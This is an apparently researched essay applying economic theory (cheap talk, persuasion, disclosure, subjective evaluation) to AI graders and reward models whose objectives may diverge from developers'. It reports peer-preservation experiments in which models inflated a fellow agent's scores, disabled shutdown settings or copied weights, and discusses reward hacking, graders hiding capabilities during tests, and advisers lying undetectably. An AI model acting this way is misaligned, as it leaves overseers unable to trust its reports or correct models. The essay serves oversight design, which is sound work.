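# Designing feedback from AI graders and reward models whose objectives may differ from the developer's

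## AI graders and what it means for their objectives to diverge

An AI grader is a model whose scores or choices a developer uses to train or select another model. Most graders are either reward models or judges. A reward model is a neural network that maps an output to a single number, usually trained on examples of preferred and rejected text. A judge is an ordinary language model prompted to score an output or pick the better of two. Developers turned to both because human assessment is slow and expensive, and a training run produces far more text than people could read. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that a reward model does the same job as an automatic evaluation metric, since both take in text and return a measure of its quality. But a metric informs the people who build the model, while a reward model's number is used directly in training.

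A grader's scores can favour outcomes that the developer does not want. Training then moves the model towards those outcomes and raises the average score, so the model appears to be improving. The developer can respond by changing the rating scale, the information the grader receives, its influence on the reward, or the checks on its reports. Many designs for AI graders start from decades of work by economists on a closely related problem, in which pay depends on a supervisor's opinion that no court can verify.

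### The training loop

The model being trained, here called the graded model, receives a prompt and produces one or more outputs. The grader scores or compares them. An update then adjusts the graded model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, which is the only way the grader influences the model. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

Preference optimisation works on pairs. For a given prompt the grader marks output y₊ as better than output y₋. Write g(y) for the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), where π(y) is the probability the model now gives to an output and π₀(y) the probability it gave before this training began. The update reduces the loss

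−log σ( β · ( g(y₊) − g(y₋) ) ),

in which σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the direction of the verdict enters, so "slightly better" and "far better" have the same effect.

Group-relative reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well. The model writes several outputs to the same prompt, and the update weights each one by its score minus the group's average. Outputs above the average become more likely, outputs below it less likely. (Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the weights and leaves their signs alone.)

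Suppose four outputs, A to D, deserve scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5 on a ten-point scale. An accurate grader gives those scores. A second grader adds three points to any output that flatters the user, and only C does.

| Output | Accurate score | Weight in the update | Tilted score | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | 8 | +1.25 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.75 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 8 | +1.25 |
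| D | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1.75 |

Training now reinforces output C as strongly as the best answer in the group, although accurate grading would have discouraged it. Output B's weight falls even though the grader scored it correctly, because the group average rose. Training on pairs also goes wrong here, because the grader now scores C above B. But B should score one point higher than C, so a half-point tilt toward C would not have changed their order, whereas any tilt changes the group-relative weights.

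Leniency, a bias towards higher scores than the work deserves, is a milder problem when it applies equally to every output. If the grader adds two points to all four outputs, the average rises by two and every weight stays the same. If it adds four, the 10-point cap makes the scores 10, 10, 9 and 9, and A's lead over B disappears. Leniency therefore distorts this kind of training when it is uneven or would push scores past the top of the scale.

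### Grader bias, and what it is not

A grader's score for an output y can be written as s(y) = v(y) + b(y) + e, where v(y) is the developer's own valuation, b(y) is grader bias, and e is random error that averages zero. Grader bias is the systematic difference between the grader's score and the developer's valuation.

A given bias in the reward does more damage the harder the developer optimises. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard theory of reward training, in which the finished model gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β). Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for y, s(y) is the reward score, and a lower β lets the model move further from its starting point. A bias of b points towards one output multiplies its odds against an unfavoured output by exp(b/β). A one-point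 bias therefore multiplies those odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

Random error, unlike bias, has no consistent direction. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and repeated every set-up unchanged at temperature zero, the setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Individual verdicts still changed between identical runs, while the aggregate scores stayed similar. Such noise slows training, and taking more samples reduces it but does not reduce bias. Yorke also found that when the judge's criteria put accuracy first, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than unchanged reruns would explain, yet the aggregate score barely moved. What a judge favours can therefore change while the average stays stable, and in training each of the changed verdicts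 would be a signal to the model.

A grader can also give a bad output a high score because the output misleads it. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair et al., 2026) lists earlier studies in which graders relied on surface features, favoured longer answers or were swayed by stylistic cues. Better information fixes this problem, because an unbiased grader would agree with the developer if it had the facts it missed. Misleading the grader is one way of reward hacking, in which the graded model earns reward through a flaw in the reward signal instead of by doing the intended task. The model can exploit a misled grader, a biased grader or a badly written instruction equally well.

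The last case is an incomplete rubric, where the grader applies the developer's instructions faithfully but the instructions omit something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The training room has no obstacles, but in deployment a vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover whose contract also omitted vases would walk around it, because law and custom supply the missing term. A grader with the robot's rubric would give full marks despite the broken vase, without being biased in the sense used here.

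A developer can look for the source of a grader's errors by changing one thing at a time. Errors that disappear when the grader runs repeatedly were random, those that disappear when it gets the missing facts came from a misleading output, and those that disappear when the rubric is amended came from the rubric. Any errors that remain may come from bias. These causes are not always easy to separate. For example, a preference for long answers might be a shortcut that better evidence would correct, or it might persist however much information the grader has.

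### Three senses of a grader's objective

A grader's objective can mean just a fixed bias, where the network consistently scores some kinds of content higher than the developer would, regardless of what follows from the score. Researchers have observed this repeatedly. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They ranked single words by the scores the models gave them as answers to 54 prompts of the form "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words of agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while the latter favoured words of communion, such as "love". When the group trained its own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and persisted despite training on human preference data.

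That study used one-word answers, which are very different from the text that reward models usually score, so it doesn't show how much such a tilt matters in a finished product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from production. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same task without them. A group-relative update acts on exactly that within-task difference. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found examples full of such creatures in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality. Goblins are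 harmless, but the same mechanism could reinforce and spread a harmful habit.

In a stronger sense, a judge's objectives diverge from the developer's when its verdict on the same text changes with the consequences it expects. Gupta and colleagues observed such changes in judges whose prompts described what would happen to the graded model. They suspect the cause is a trained habit of avoiding conflict rather than reasoning about outcomes, so it has not been established that the judges were acting strategically.

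A grader's objective diverges from the developer's in the strongest sense when the grader pursues a different goal across cases. It reports accurately only where accuracy serves that goal, so its errors look unrelated one by one but together advance the goal. That a grader does this in a real training run is a supposition. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It reports that all eight models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another AI model without being told to. One scenario tests whether a model inflates its score when evaluating twenty outputs of a fellow agent against a benchmark. The agent is removed if it scores below a threshold, and the data ensure that an honest score falls below it. Other scenarios gave models the chance to disable a shutdown setting or copy the peer's weights to another server.

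*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, reran the experiments on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size differed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were more than 20 percentage points away from the original. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee facing dismissal, the four models tested protected the human about as much, which is evidence against any special loyalty among AI systems. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found no common pattern in a separate experiment on four models. Some overrode the task, some refused it on principle, and some complied in full.

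These experiments present the peer, the shared history and the threat to the model within a single task. A goal in the strong sense would have to persist over thousands of gradings in which nothing prompts it, and the replication could not establish what causes the behaviour even in the short scenarios. The experiments may show only a more dramatic case of a model changing its verdict because of the expected consequences. Developers still have reason to plan for a grader with a goal, because it could behave well while being measured, whereas a fixed bias can be measured once and corrected.

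None of this requires a view on whether a grader has desires. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers three readings of "AI preferences". On the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On the metaphorical, or as-if, reading, a system that chooses consistently can be described as if it maximised some utility function, as economists do with shoppers whose minds they cannot inspect. The normative reading treats preference maximisation as a benchmark that capable systems competing in markets should come to approach. The as-if reading is enough for most of the theory of graders, but it requires stable choices. A fixed reward model meets this condition easily because it assigns each output a number, which guarantees a consistent ranking. A prompted judge meets it less well, given Yorke's reruns, and Bergemann and colleagues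 accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt.

### A game with three parties

Training is then a game between the developer, the grader and the graded model. The developer moves first and fixes the rubric, the rating scale, the information each model receives and the rule that turns reports into updates. The graded model then produces an output, the grader receives some version of it and sends a report, and the update follows. The developer cares about v, the real quality of the work. Training pushes the graded model towards a high s, whatever s contains, while the grader's reports favour v + b. Bergemann and colleagues formalise a version of this game in which a weak, possibly biased monitor regulates a stronger actor.

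When a grader's objective conflicts with the developer's, the graded model's behaviour shows which one training has taught it to follow. OpenAI has built a test of this. Researchers first train a model to believe that the grader rewards a certain coding style. If the model then adopts that style, the result is ambiguous, because it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. The researchers therefore have the user or the company's leadership prefer a different style from the one the grader supposedly rewards, and observe which the model follows.

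Information design is the branch of economics that studies how the distribution of information affects what strategic parties do. For AI graders, the developer decides whether the grader learns which model wrote an output or what a low score will lead to. The developer also decides whether the grader reports a number from one to ten, a pass or fail, or a written critique, and whether that report enters the training update directly or goes to a person who can overrule it. Each choice can change the outcome without changing the grader's bias, which makes information design attractive to a developer who cannot remove that bias.

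### Origins of the question

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared AI reward functions to contracts in economics. A complete contract would specify a worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are always incomplete, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, cannot afford to write them all down, or cannot prove afterwards what happened. They argued that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, and that developers should therefore design for a permanent gap between the reward and what people value. They called a system with any such gap "weakly strategic", because it pursues its own reward even at people's expense. They reserved "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their rewards or manipulate people, and described their conclusions about those systems as speculative. Their analysis centres on a designer and an agent,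 without a biased grader between them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the informational side in its 2025 research agenda. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers what a strategic AI would choose to reveal and whether mechanisms could make it reveal more. It refers researchers to theories of cheap talk (unverifiable messages that don't directly affect payoffs), the disclosure of verifiable evidence, persuasion, and delegation. It also notes that, unlike in most of the economics it draws on, reinforcement learning can change the AI's utility function in response to the AI's earlier actions, and an AI that knows it is being trained may act to avoid the change.

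The institute's funding programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it has since grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. One grant went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues for work on mechanism and information design, and their September 2026 paper with Andrew Koh acknowledges it. The paper is theoretical, and they describe its examples as deliberately stylised. They also concede that the framework is static, so it largely leaves out the difference that the agenda had singled out, which is that training changes one party's preferences.

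## What a report is worth when the grader wants a different outcome

A grader can know exactly how good an output is and still misreport it, because it wants the developer to treat the output as better than it is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information gets through in such a situation. In its model of cheap talk, a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a costless, unverifiable message, and the receiver then acts. The paper shows that the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With the grader as sender and the developer as receiver, this result limits how fine-grained a biased grader's scores can usefully be.

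### Why exact scores collapse into bands

Suppose quality, θ, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The grader sees θ and sends a report, and the developer then chooses an action a, such as how much credit to give the output. The developer loses (a − θ)² and the grader loses (a − θ − b)², so the developer does best when the action equals quality, and the grader does best when it exceeds quality by b. Both know b. (Bergemann and colleagues use the same losses in most of their AI examples, but leave b unknown.) Let b be 1/20, or half a point on a ten-point scale.

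If the developer believed every report, a grader looking at an output worth 0.50 would report 0.55 and get the action it wants. A developer who expects this subtracts 0.05 from every report, so the grader reports 0.60. However much the developer subtracts, the grader can add the same amount to its report. Exact honesty is therefore not an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own).

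Coarse reports remain credible because they don't let the grader exaggerate slightly. Suppose the grader can report only "low", "middle" or "high", and the developer sets its action to the average quality of the outputs that receive each report. Moving an output from "middle" to "high" then raises the action by far more than 0.05. The grader wants that large an increase only for outputs close to the boundary.

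The boundaries follow from one condition, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT game theory course, derives. At a cut-off the grader must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so its preferred action there, the cut-off plus b, lies halfway between the two actions those reports produce. With uniform quality each action is the midpoint of its band, and the condition reduces to

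θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each band is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 1/20 the step is 0.2, so three bands have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These add up to 1 when w is 0.133, which puts the cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467 and the developer's three actions at 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. At the upper cut-off the grader prefers an action of 0.517, which is 0.217 from both 0.300 and 0.733. A fourth band does not fit, because even if the lowest band had zero width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

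The developer's expected loss is the variance in quality that remains within the bands, about 0.0159. It would be 0.0833 with no report and 0 with honest reports of exact quality. Three equal bands would cut the loss to 0.0093 if the grader reported them honestly, but it would place every output between 0.283 and 0.333 in the middle band instead of the bottom one.

The top band is the widest and least informative, and it accounts for about four-fifths of the loss. A low mark goes against the grader's objective, so the developer can believe it even when it is fairly precise. Because a high mark serves that objective, it is credible only if it covers a wide range. (With a harsh grader, the widest band is at the bottom instead.) This is a problem for training, which is supposed to move outputs towards the top, where marks are least informative. The same bias also matters more as outputs become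 more similar in quality. If quality is spread evenly over a range no wider than 4b, which is 0.2 here, only one band fits and the report is uninformative.

The maximum number of bands, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With N bands, the expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

| Bias b | In points out of ten | Most bands | Width of top band | Developer's expected loss |
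|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 |

A longer rating scale would not get around this. For any two actions that the grader's reports can bring about, there is a cut-off quality at which the grader is indifferent between them. The grader prefers the lower action for every output below the cut-off and the higher action for every output above it, so the cut-off lies between the two actions. The grader's preferred action at the cut-off is b higher than the cut-off and also lies between them. The two actions must therefore be at least b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that these interval equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof of the same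 theorem.

More elaborate exchanges do not help much either. Wolitzky describes a protocol by Krishna and Morgan for a bias of 0.10. The grader first reports whether quality exceeds 0.2. If it does, a lottery gives the grader a 5/9 chance to report whether quality also exceeds 0.4. A grader that exaggerates at the first step risks having "above 0.2" stand as its only report, which would give a poor output far more credit than the grader wants. The expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. At that bias, even a trusted mediator who adds noise optimally to the grader's messages can do no better.

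These figures also assume the most informative equilibrium. There is always a babbling equilibrium too, in which the grader's reports are unrelated to quality, the developer ignores them, and neither side gains by changing alone. Both have lower expected losses in the informative one. The grader's expected loss is always the developer's plus b², so it is about 0.0184 with three bands, compared with 0.0025 if reports were honest. The grader would therefore do better if it could commit to honest reports in advance.

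### A grader that can commit to a rule

In the quadratic example, the grader and developer have a good deal in common, since neither wants a terrible output treated as excellent. A grader that wants every output accepted doesn't share that interest. According to Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), messages can be informative only if different types of sender prefer different actions by the receiver. Otherwise, they all send whichever message works best. This grader doesn't meet that condition. If "pass" leads to acceptance, it passes every output, so "pass" carries no information.

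*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who wants a different outcome from the receiver but can commit to a rule for turning facts into messages. The sender chooses and reveals the rule before learning the facts, and cannot depart from it afterwards. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions, but the same numbers apply to grading. Suppose 30% of outputs are good, and the developer accepts an output if at least 50% confident that it is good. Without a report, the developer rejects every output.

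The grader's best rule passes every good output and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Good outputs are 30% of the total and the bad ones that pass are another 30%, so 60% of outputs pass and exactly half of those are good. The developer accepts every output that passes, although it knows that 70% of all outputs are bad and that the grader designed the rule to get as many accepted as possible.

The only constraint on the grader is that the developer's confidence that an output is good, averaged over the grader's messages, must equal the base rate. Here the confidence is 0% after a fail and 50% after a pass, and 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 50% = 30%. If the developer accepts an output only when its confidence is at least t, the accepted share cannot exceed 0.3/t. With a threshold of 80%, that share is at most 37.5%, and the grader can pass only about one in nine bad outputs.

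At the 50% bar, the grader's report doesn't help the developer, which decides correctly on 70% of outputs, the same as if it rejected everything. If the developer regards both kinds of error as equally bad but holds to an 80% bar, it decides correctly on 92.5%. To get this benefit, it has to reject outputs in which it is, say, 60% confident, even though accepting them would look sensible case by case. There is no gain if the developer sets the bar at 80% only because it considers a bad acceptance four times as harmful as a missed good output, because the grader's best rule then leaves the developer exactly as well off, by its own standards, as rejecting everything.

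A grader also has to know the bar for acceptance to exploit it. Robertson studied the prosecutor's problem with a judge who feels the loss from a wrongful conviction more strongly, and found that persuasion benefits the prosecutor even when this aversion is extreme, provided the prosecutor does not underestimate it. A grader that designs its rule for a 50% bar when the real bar is 80% gets nothing accepted.

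Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with this power does at least as well as it would under any other form of communication. So if a developer knows the base rate and reads reports correctly, 60% and 37.5% are the most that any grader could get accepted.

### Reward models, judges and commitment

A frozen reward model looks like a committed sender. Its parameters determine the score of every possible output before training starts, and it cannot change a score in anticipation of its effects. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment include a school that adopts a coarse grading policy and an agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals.

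But nobody chose the reward model's rule to persuade the developer. Its bias is a by-product of pretraining and preference data, so the 60% figure is a worst case rather than a prediction of what an actual reward model will do. Kamenica (2019) also restricts the theory to decision-makers who understand how their information is generated, and the developer lacks that understanding. A developer can query a reward model on as many outputs as it likes and still not notice that the model favours goblins.

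The comparison also fails because a reward model applies its rule to text, and training changes the text. Suppose the three-sevenths of bad outputs that pass are the ones that flatter the user. Once the graded model has learned to always flatter, every bad output passes. If 30% of outputs are still good, the chance that a passing output is good falls from 50% to 30%, even though the reward model's parameters haven't changed.

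A prompted judge is closer to the sender in a cheap-talk model. It forms its verdict after reading the output, and its prompt may describe what the verdict will lead to. Such descriptions were enough to shift verdicts in experiments by Gupta and colleagues. But a judge's parameters are also frozen, and with a fixed prompt it applies nearly the same rule to every output. The band result depends on a grader that responds to the developer's discounting, as when the report rose from 0.55 to 0.60 because the developer subtracted 0.05. A judge with no information about the subtraction cannot adjust for it. If such a judge adds 0.05 to every score, the developer can subtract 0.05 and recover the exact quality.

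The value of a grader's reports therefore depends on whether they adapt to how the developer uses them. A reward model can stop resembling a committed sender if the developer keeps retraining it on decisions based on its scores. A judge's reports can become cheap talk if its prompt states the pass mark.

Many graders will fall between always following their rubric and always reporting whatever suits their own objective. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose report follows an official rule with some probability and otherwise carries whatever message the country's leader chooses. The firm that reads the report cannot tell which has happened. Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory game with the same structure, in which the sender's earlier commitment determines the message only with a known probability. A judge that normally follows its rubric, but departs from it when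 something in the prompt draws attention to the consequences, fits this description better than either extreme.

### Evidence that a grader can withhold but not forge

Both theories so far concern bare assertions. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product or report it vaguely, but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes that the salesman hides only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

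The argument works by unravelling. Suppose a grader always wants more credit for an output and can prove the quality of any output it sees, but stays silent about everything below 0.6. The developer then estimates the quality of an undisclosed output at about 0.3, the average for that range. This gives the grader a reason to reveal any output above 0.3, such as one worth 0.5. Once the grader stays silent only about outputs between 0 and 0.3, the developer lowers its estimate to 0.15, and the grader has a reason to reveal still more. The process ends when only the very worst outputs remain undisclosed.

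A grader's evidence must be checkable by the developer without trusting the grader. A failing test counts if the developer runs it. A quoted error counts if a program can find the passage in the output and the developer can see that it is wrong. A written critique with neither, however detailed, is cheap talk in the game theory sense, because the developer can't verify it.

A report's value also depends on whether its evidence proves faults or quality. Failing tests and quoted errors prove faults. A harsh grader will report every fault it can prove, so it is a good sign if it reports none. A lenient grader will withhold the same evidence, so a report with no faults tells the developer little about whether the output is flawless. To learn more from a lenient grader, the developer has to ask for proof of quality, such as a computer-verifiable proof or a full set of tests that the output passes,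 and treat a pass without it as a fail.

In the example where 30% of outputs are good and the grader's objective is to have every output accepted, the three kinds of communication lead to very different results. Accepting a good output or rejecting a bad one counts as a correct decision.

| What the grader can do | Developer's bar | Outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make unverifiable claims | 50% | 0% | 70% |
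| Commit to a rule | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Commit to a rule | 80% | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| Prove that good outputs are good | 50% | 30% | 100% |

Unravelling fails when the developer does not know whether the grader has evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines the case where the receiver is unsure both of the facts and of how much the sender knows about them. Suppose quality is again uniform from 0 to 1, but the grader can prove it for only half of the outputs. The grader may then be silent because it has no proof, so the developer cannot assume that silence means the lowest quality. In equilibrium, the developer values an output at 0.41 when the grader is silent, and the grader hides its evidence about every output worth less than that. If the grader can prove quality 90% of the time, it hides evidence only about outputs worth less than 0.24.

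A developer could estimate how often a grader finds evidence by testing it on outputs whose quality the developer already knows. But Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI system can hide capabilities it has, though it cannot fake those it lacks. If a grader deliberately fails to find evidence during the test, the developer will underestimate how often it can find evidence, and will be more likely to believe it when it later withholds evidence and reports finding none.

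Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a case between provable facts and assertions that carry no penalty for lying. The sender can say anything but is penalized more the further its message is from the truth. Training a grader for accuracy might create a similar penalty. Developers would need to measure whether it outweighs the grader's interest in a particular outcome.

### Relaxing the assumptions

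In Crawford and Sobel's model, the developer knows the grader's bias. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI adviser that may be either fully aligned with or fully opposed to the person it advises. In its example, 40% of patients need a treatment, and the designer gains 1 for each correct treatment and loses 1 for each incorrect one. The AI receives an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, which gives an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, the groups are the same but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller group need treatment. That report matches the known 40% base rate, so the designer cannot detect the lie, treats the wrong 60% and gets −0.6. Ignoring the AI yields 0. If these are the only two possibilities, consulting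 the AI is worthwhile only when the designer is more than 60% confident that it is aligned. Checking a grader's overall pass rate against a known average would miss this kind of lie too.

The persuasion results also assume that both sides agree on the base rate. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, starts from a case in which a politician gains nothing by persuading a bureaucrat who shares her prior beliefs, and then lets those beliefs differ. For a developer, the danger is overconfidence in the graded model. Suppose the developer believes that 40% of outputs are good when the true figure is 30%. The grader can pass all the good outputs and two-thirds of the bad ones, and the developer will still think that half of what passes is good. In fact only 39% is. If the developer accepts everything that passes, it decides correctly on 53% of outputs, compared with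 70% if it rejected everything. Training changes the base rate continually, so an estimate that was once correct can become outdated.

A grader can also be at a disadvantage because it has less information than the developer. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a case in which an experienced judge knows the prior probability of guilt and an inexperienced prosecutor does not. A developer that regularly has people check a random sample of outputs could have the same advantage over a grader that is given one output at a time.

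The assumptions are too pessimistic when quality has more than one dimension, as it usually does. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants to sell either one, and knows what each is worth to the buyer. Saying that both are excellent achieves nothing. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A grader that is equally lenient towards all outputs may likewise rank two of them honestly. This doesn't help if the grader favours something that only one output contains, such as flattery. Even the seller's honesty depends on complete indifference about which good is sold, so a small commission on one of them could determine which one the seller calls better.

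Two graders with different biases can, in theory, reveal the full truth between them. In a result by Battaglini that Wolitzky sets out, each sender reports only on aspects of the situation in which it has no stake, and the reports are then combined. The biases must point in different directions, which is at least plausible for reward models built on different base models. But Ambrus and Takahashi showed that full revelation can fail when the possible states are bounded, as they are on any rating scale.

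The least realistic assumption is that the developer discounts reports correctly. AISI's agenda includes the question of how sensitive the persuasion model is to bounded rationality and errors, and an ordinary training update uses the score it receives without any discount. This does little harm when the bias is small and stable. A developer that takes every report at face value chooses the grader's preferred action, θ + b, and loses only b², or 0.0025 when b is 1/20. That is less than a sixth of the loss with three bands, which is why letting a biased grader decide can be better than asking it to report. However, this comparison covers a single decision, and hard optimisation against the same score can magnify a small bias. If the grader prefers that every output be accepted, taking reports at face value does badly even in a single decision, because the developer accepts every output and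 is right only about the 30% that are good.

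## What the theory of subjective performance evaluation prescribes

An employer who pays a bonus for good work, and who alone can tell whether the work was good, saves money by calling it bad. Economists who study subjective performance evaluation, where pay depends on such unverifiable judgements, look for ways to motivate people despite this temptation. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst whose research report has a page count that both analyst and boss can check, but a value that only the boss knows. The boss resembles Crawford and Sobel's sender, except that the wish to misreport comes from the contract, under which the boss pays less after some evaluations than others. A different contract can remove that wish, but it usually has drawbacks.

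### Why a bad rating must not save money

Suppose effort costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of a good evaluation from 0.5 to 0.9. Effort is worthwhile only if a good evaluation earns the worker at least 2.5 more than a bad one, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. But once the worker has finished, the employer can save that 2.5 by reporting a bad evaluation. A worker who foresees this expects the low wage either way and makes no effort. If the employer instead promises the same wage for both evaluations, she has no reason to lie, but the worker still makes no effort because it wouldn't raise the wage.

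No choice of wages solves this if money passes only between the employer and the worker. The employer has a reason to lie unless both reports cost her the same, but the worker makes an effort only if the two reports pay him differently. Since her cost is his pay, both conditions can't hold.

Surplus burning separates what the employer pays from what the worker receives. The employer pays the full wage after either evaluation, but after a bad one, 2.5 of it goes to an outsider or to nobody instead of the worker. The worker therefore has 2.5 at stake, while the employer has nothing to gain from either report. Even a hard-working worker gets a bad evaluation one time in ten, so the expected waste is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 a period.

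In general, the waste is c(1 − p)/(p − q), where c is the cost of effort and p and q are the chances of a good evaluation with and without effort. The waste is zero if effort guarantees a good evaluation, and it grows quickly as evaluations become less informative. For example, if an idle worker got a good evaluation 80% of the time, the contract would have to put 10 at stake and would waste 1 per period, as much as the cost of effort.

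Some organisations burn actual money, such as the baseball clubs Fuchs mentions, which fine their players and give the proceeds to charity. More often the waste takes the form of a quarrel, a resignation or a dismissal. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, MacLeod (2003) used burning as shorthand for such conflicts in a single-period model, on which most later work builds.

Money burning leaves the employer indifferent between the two reports, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to be honest. If judging the work takes any effort, she is better off skipping it and reporting whatever she likes. The theory assumes that she tells the truth when she has nothing to gain from lying.

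Burning is also not always necessary. The argument above assumes that only the employer has an opinion of the work. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, Chen, Chen and Ho (2016) let the worker form a private impression as well. They prove that when each party has two possible impressions, some burning remains necessary if the two parties' impressions are positively correlated. They also construct an exception for uncorrelated impressions. Each party's impression is good half the time, the worker receives 100 if the two reports agree and nothing otherwise, and effort slightly raises the chance of agreement. Neither party can gain by lying, because the other's report is equally likely to be good or bad, and no money leaves the relationship. The exception requires exactly even odds, so it has little practical use.

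### Where to draw the line between pay levels

MacLeod mainly prescribes compressing pay, so that it varies less with performance than it would if a court could verify the evaluation. A three-grade version of the example shows why.

| Evaluation | Chance with effort | Chance without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The employer's total payment has to be the same for every grade, so the worker's pay can vary only if some of that payment is burned. Burning 3.33 after a poor evaluation is enough to motivate effort, because effort lowers the probability of that grade by 0.3, and the expected waste is 0.33. Creating the same incentive with the fair grade would mean burning 10, with an expected waste of 3. The cheapest contract therefore pays the same for fair and good work and less only for poor work, even though the employer can tell fair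 from good and a good evaluation is much better evidence of effort than a fair one.

This calculation leaves out the worker's attitude to risk. The worker in MacLeod's model is risk-averse, which would ordinarily make several small differences in pay better than one large one. The contract still has the same shape if the worker's own impression of the work is unrelated to the employer's.

MacLeod also claimed that the worker's pay should never depend on the worker's own report. Chen and colleagues found the proof invalid. The claim holds with two possible evaluations, but they give a counterexample with three.

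*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) also derives two pay levels, but for a different reason. An employer and worker have a continuing relationship, and no court enforces the bonus. The employer pays it because she would lose the benefits of future cooperation if she broke her promise, so the value of that cooperation limits how large a bonus she can credibly promise. Within this limit, the best contract pays a high wage for outcomes above a threshold and a low wage for the rest.

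Suppose that both sides can see the grade and that the largest credible bonus is 2.5. Paying it only for good work gives an incentive of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is just enough. Paying it for fair work as well gives only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so the pass mark has to fall between fair and good. With private evaluations and burning, it fell between poor and fair. If the employer in the burning example raised her pass mark to between fair and good, she would burn 2.5 after 40% of evaluations, and the expected waste would triple to 1. A demanding pass mark is therefore better when the size of the reward is limited, and an easy one is better when every failure causes a loss.

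### Delaying the verdict

Levin extended the two-level result to evaluations that only the employer sees, but considered only contracts in which she reveals each evaluation immediately. Fuchs showed that immediate disclosure is generally wasteful, especially when both sides are patient.

With two periods of the original example and no discounting, settling each period separately burns 2.5 after every bad evaluation and wastes 0.5 in total. Fuchs's contract burns 25 if both evaluations are bad and nothing otherwise.

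| Worker's plan | Chance of two bad evaluations | Expected loss from burning | Cost of effort | Total cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in both periods | 1% | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Work in one period | 5% | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
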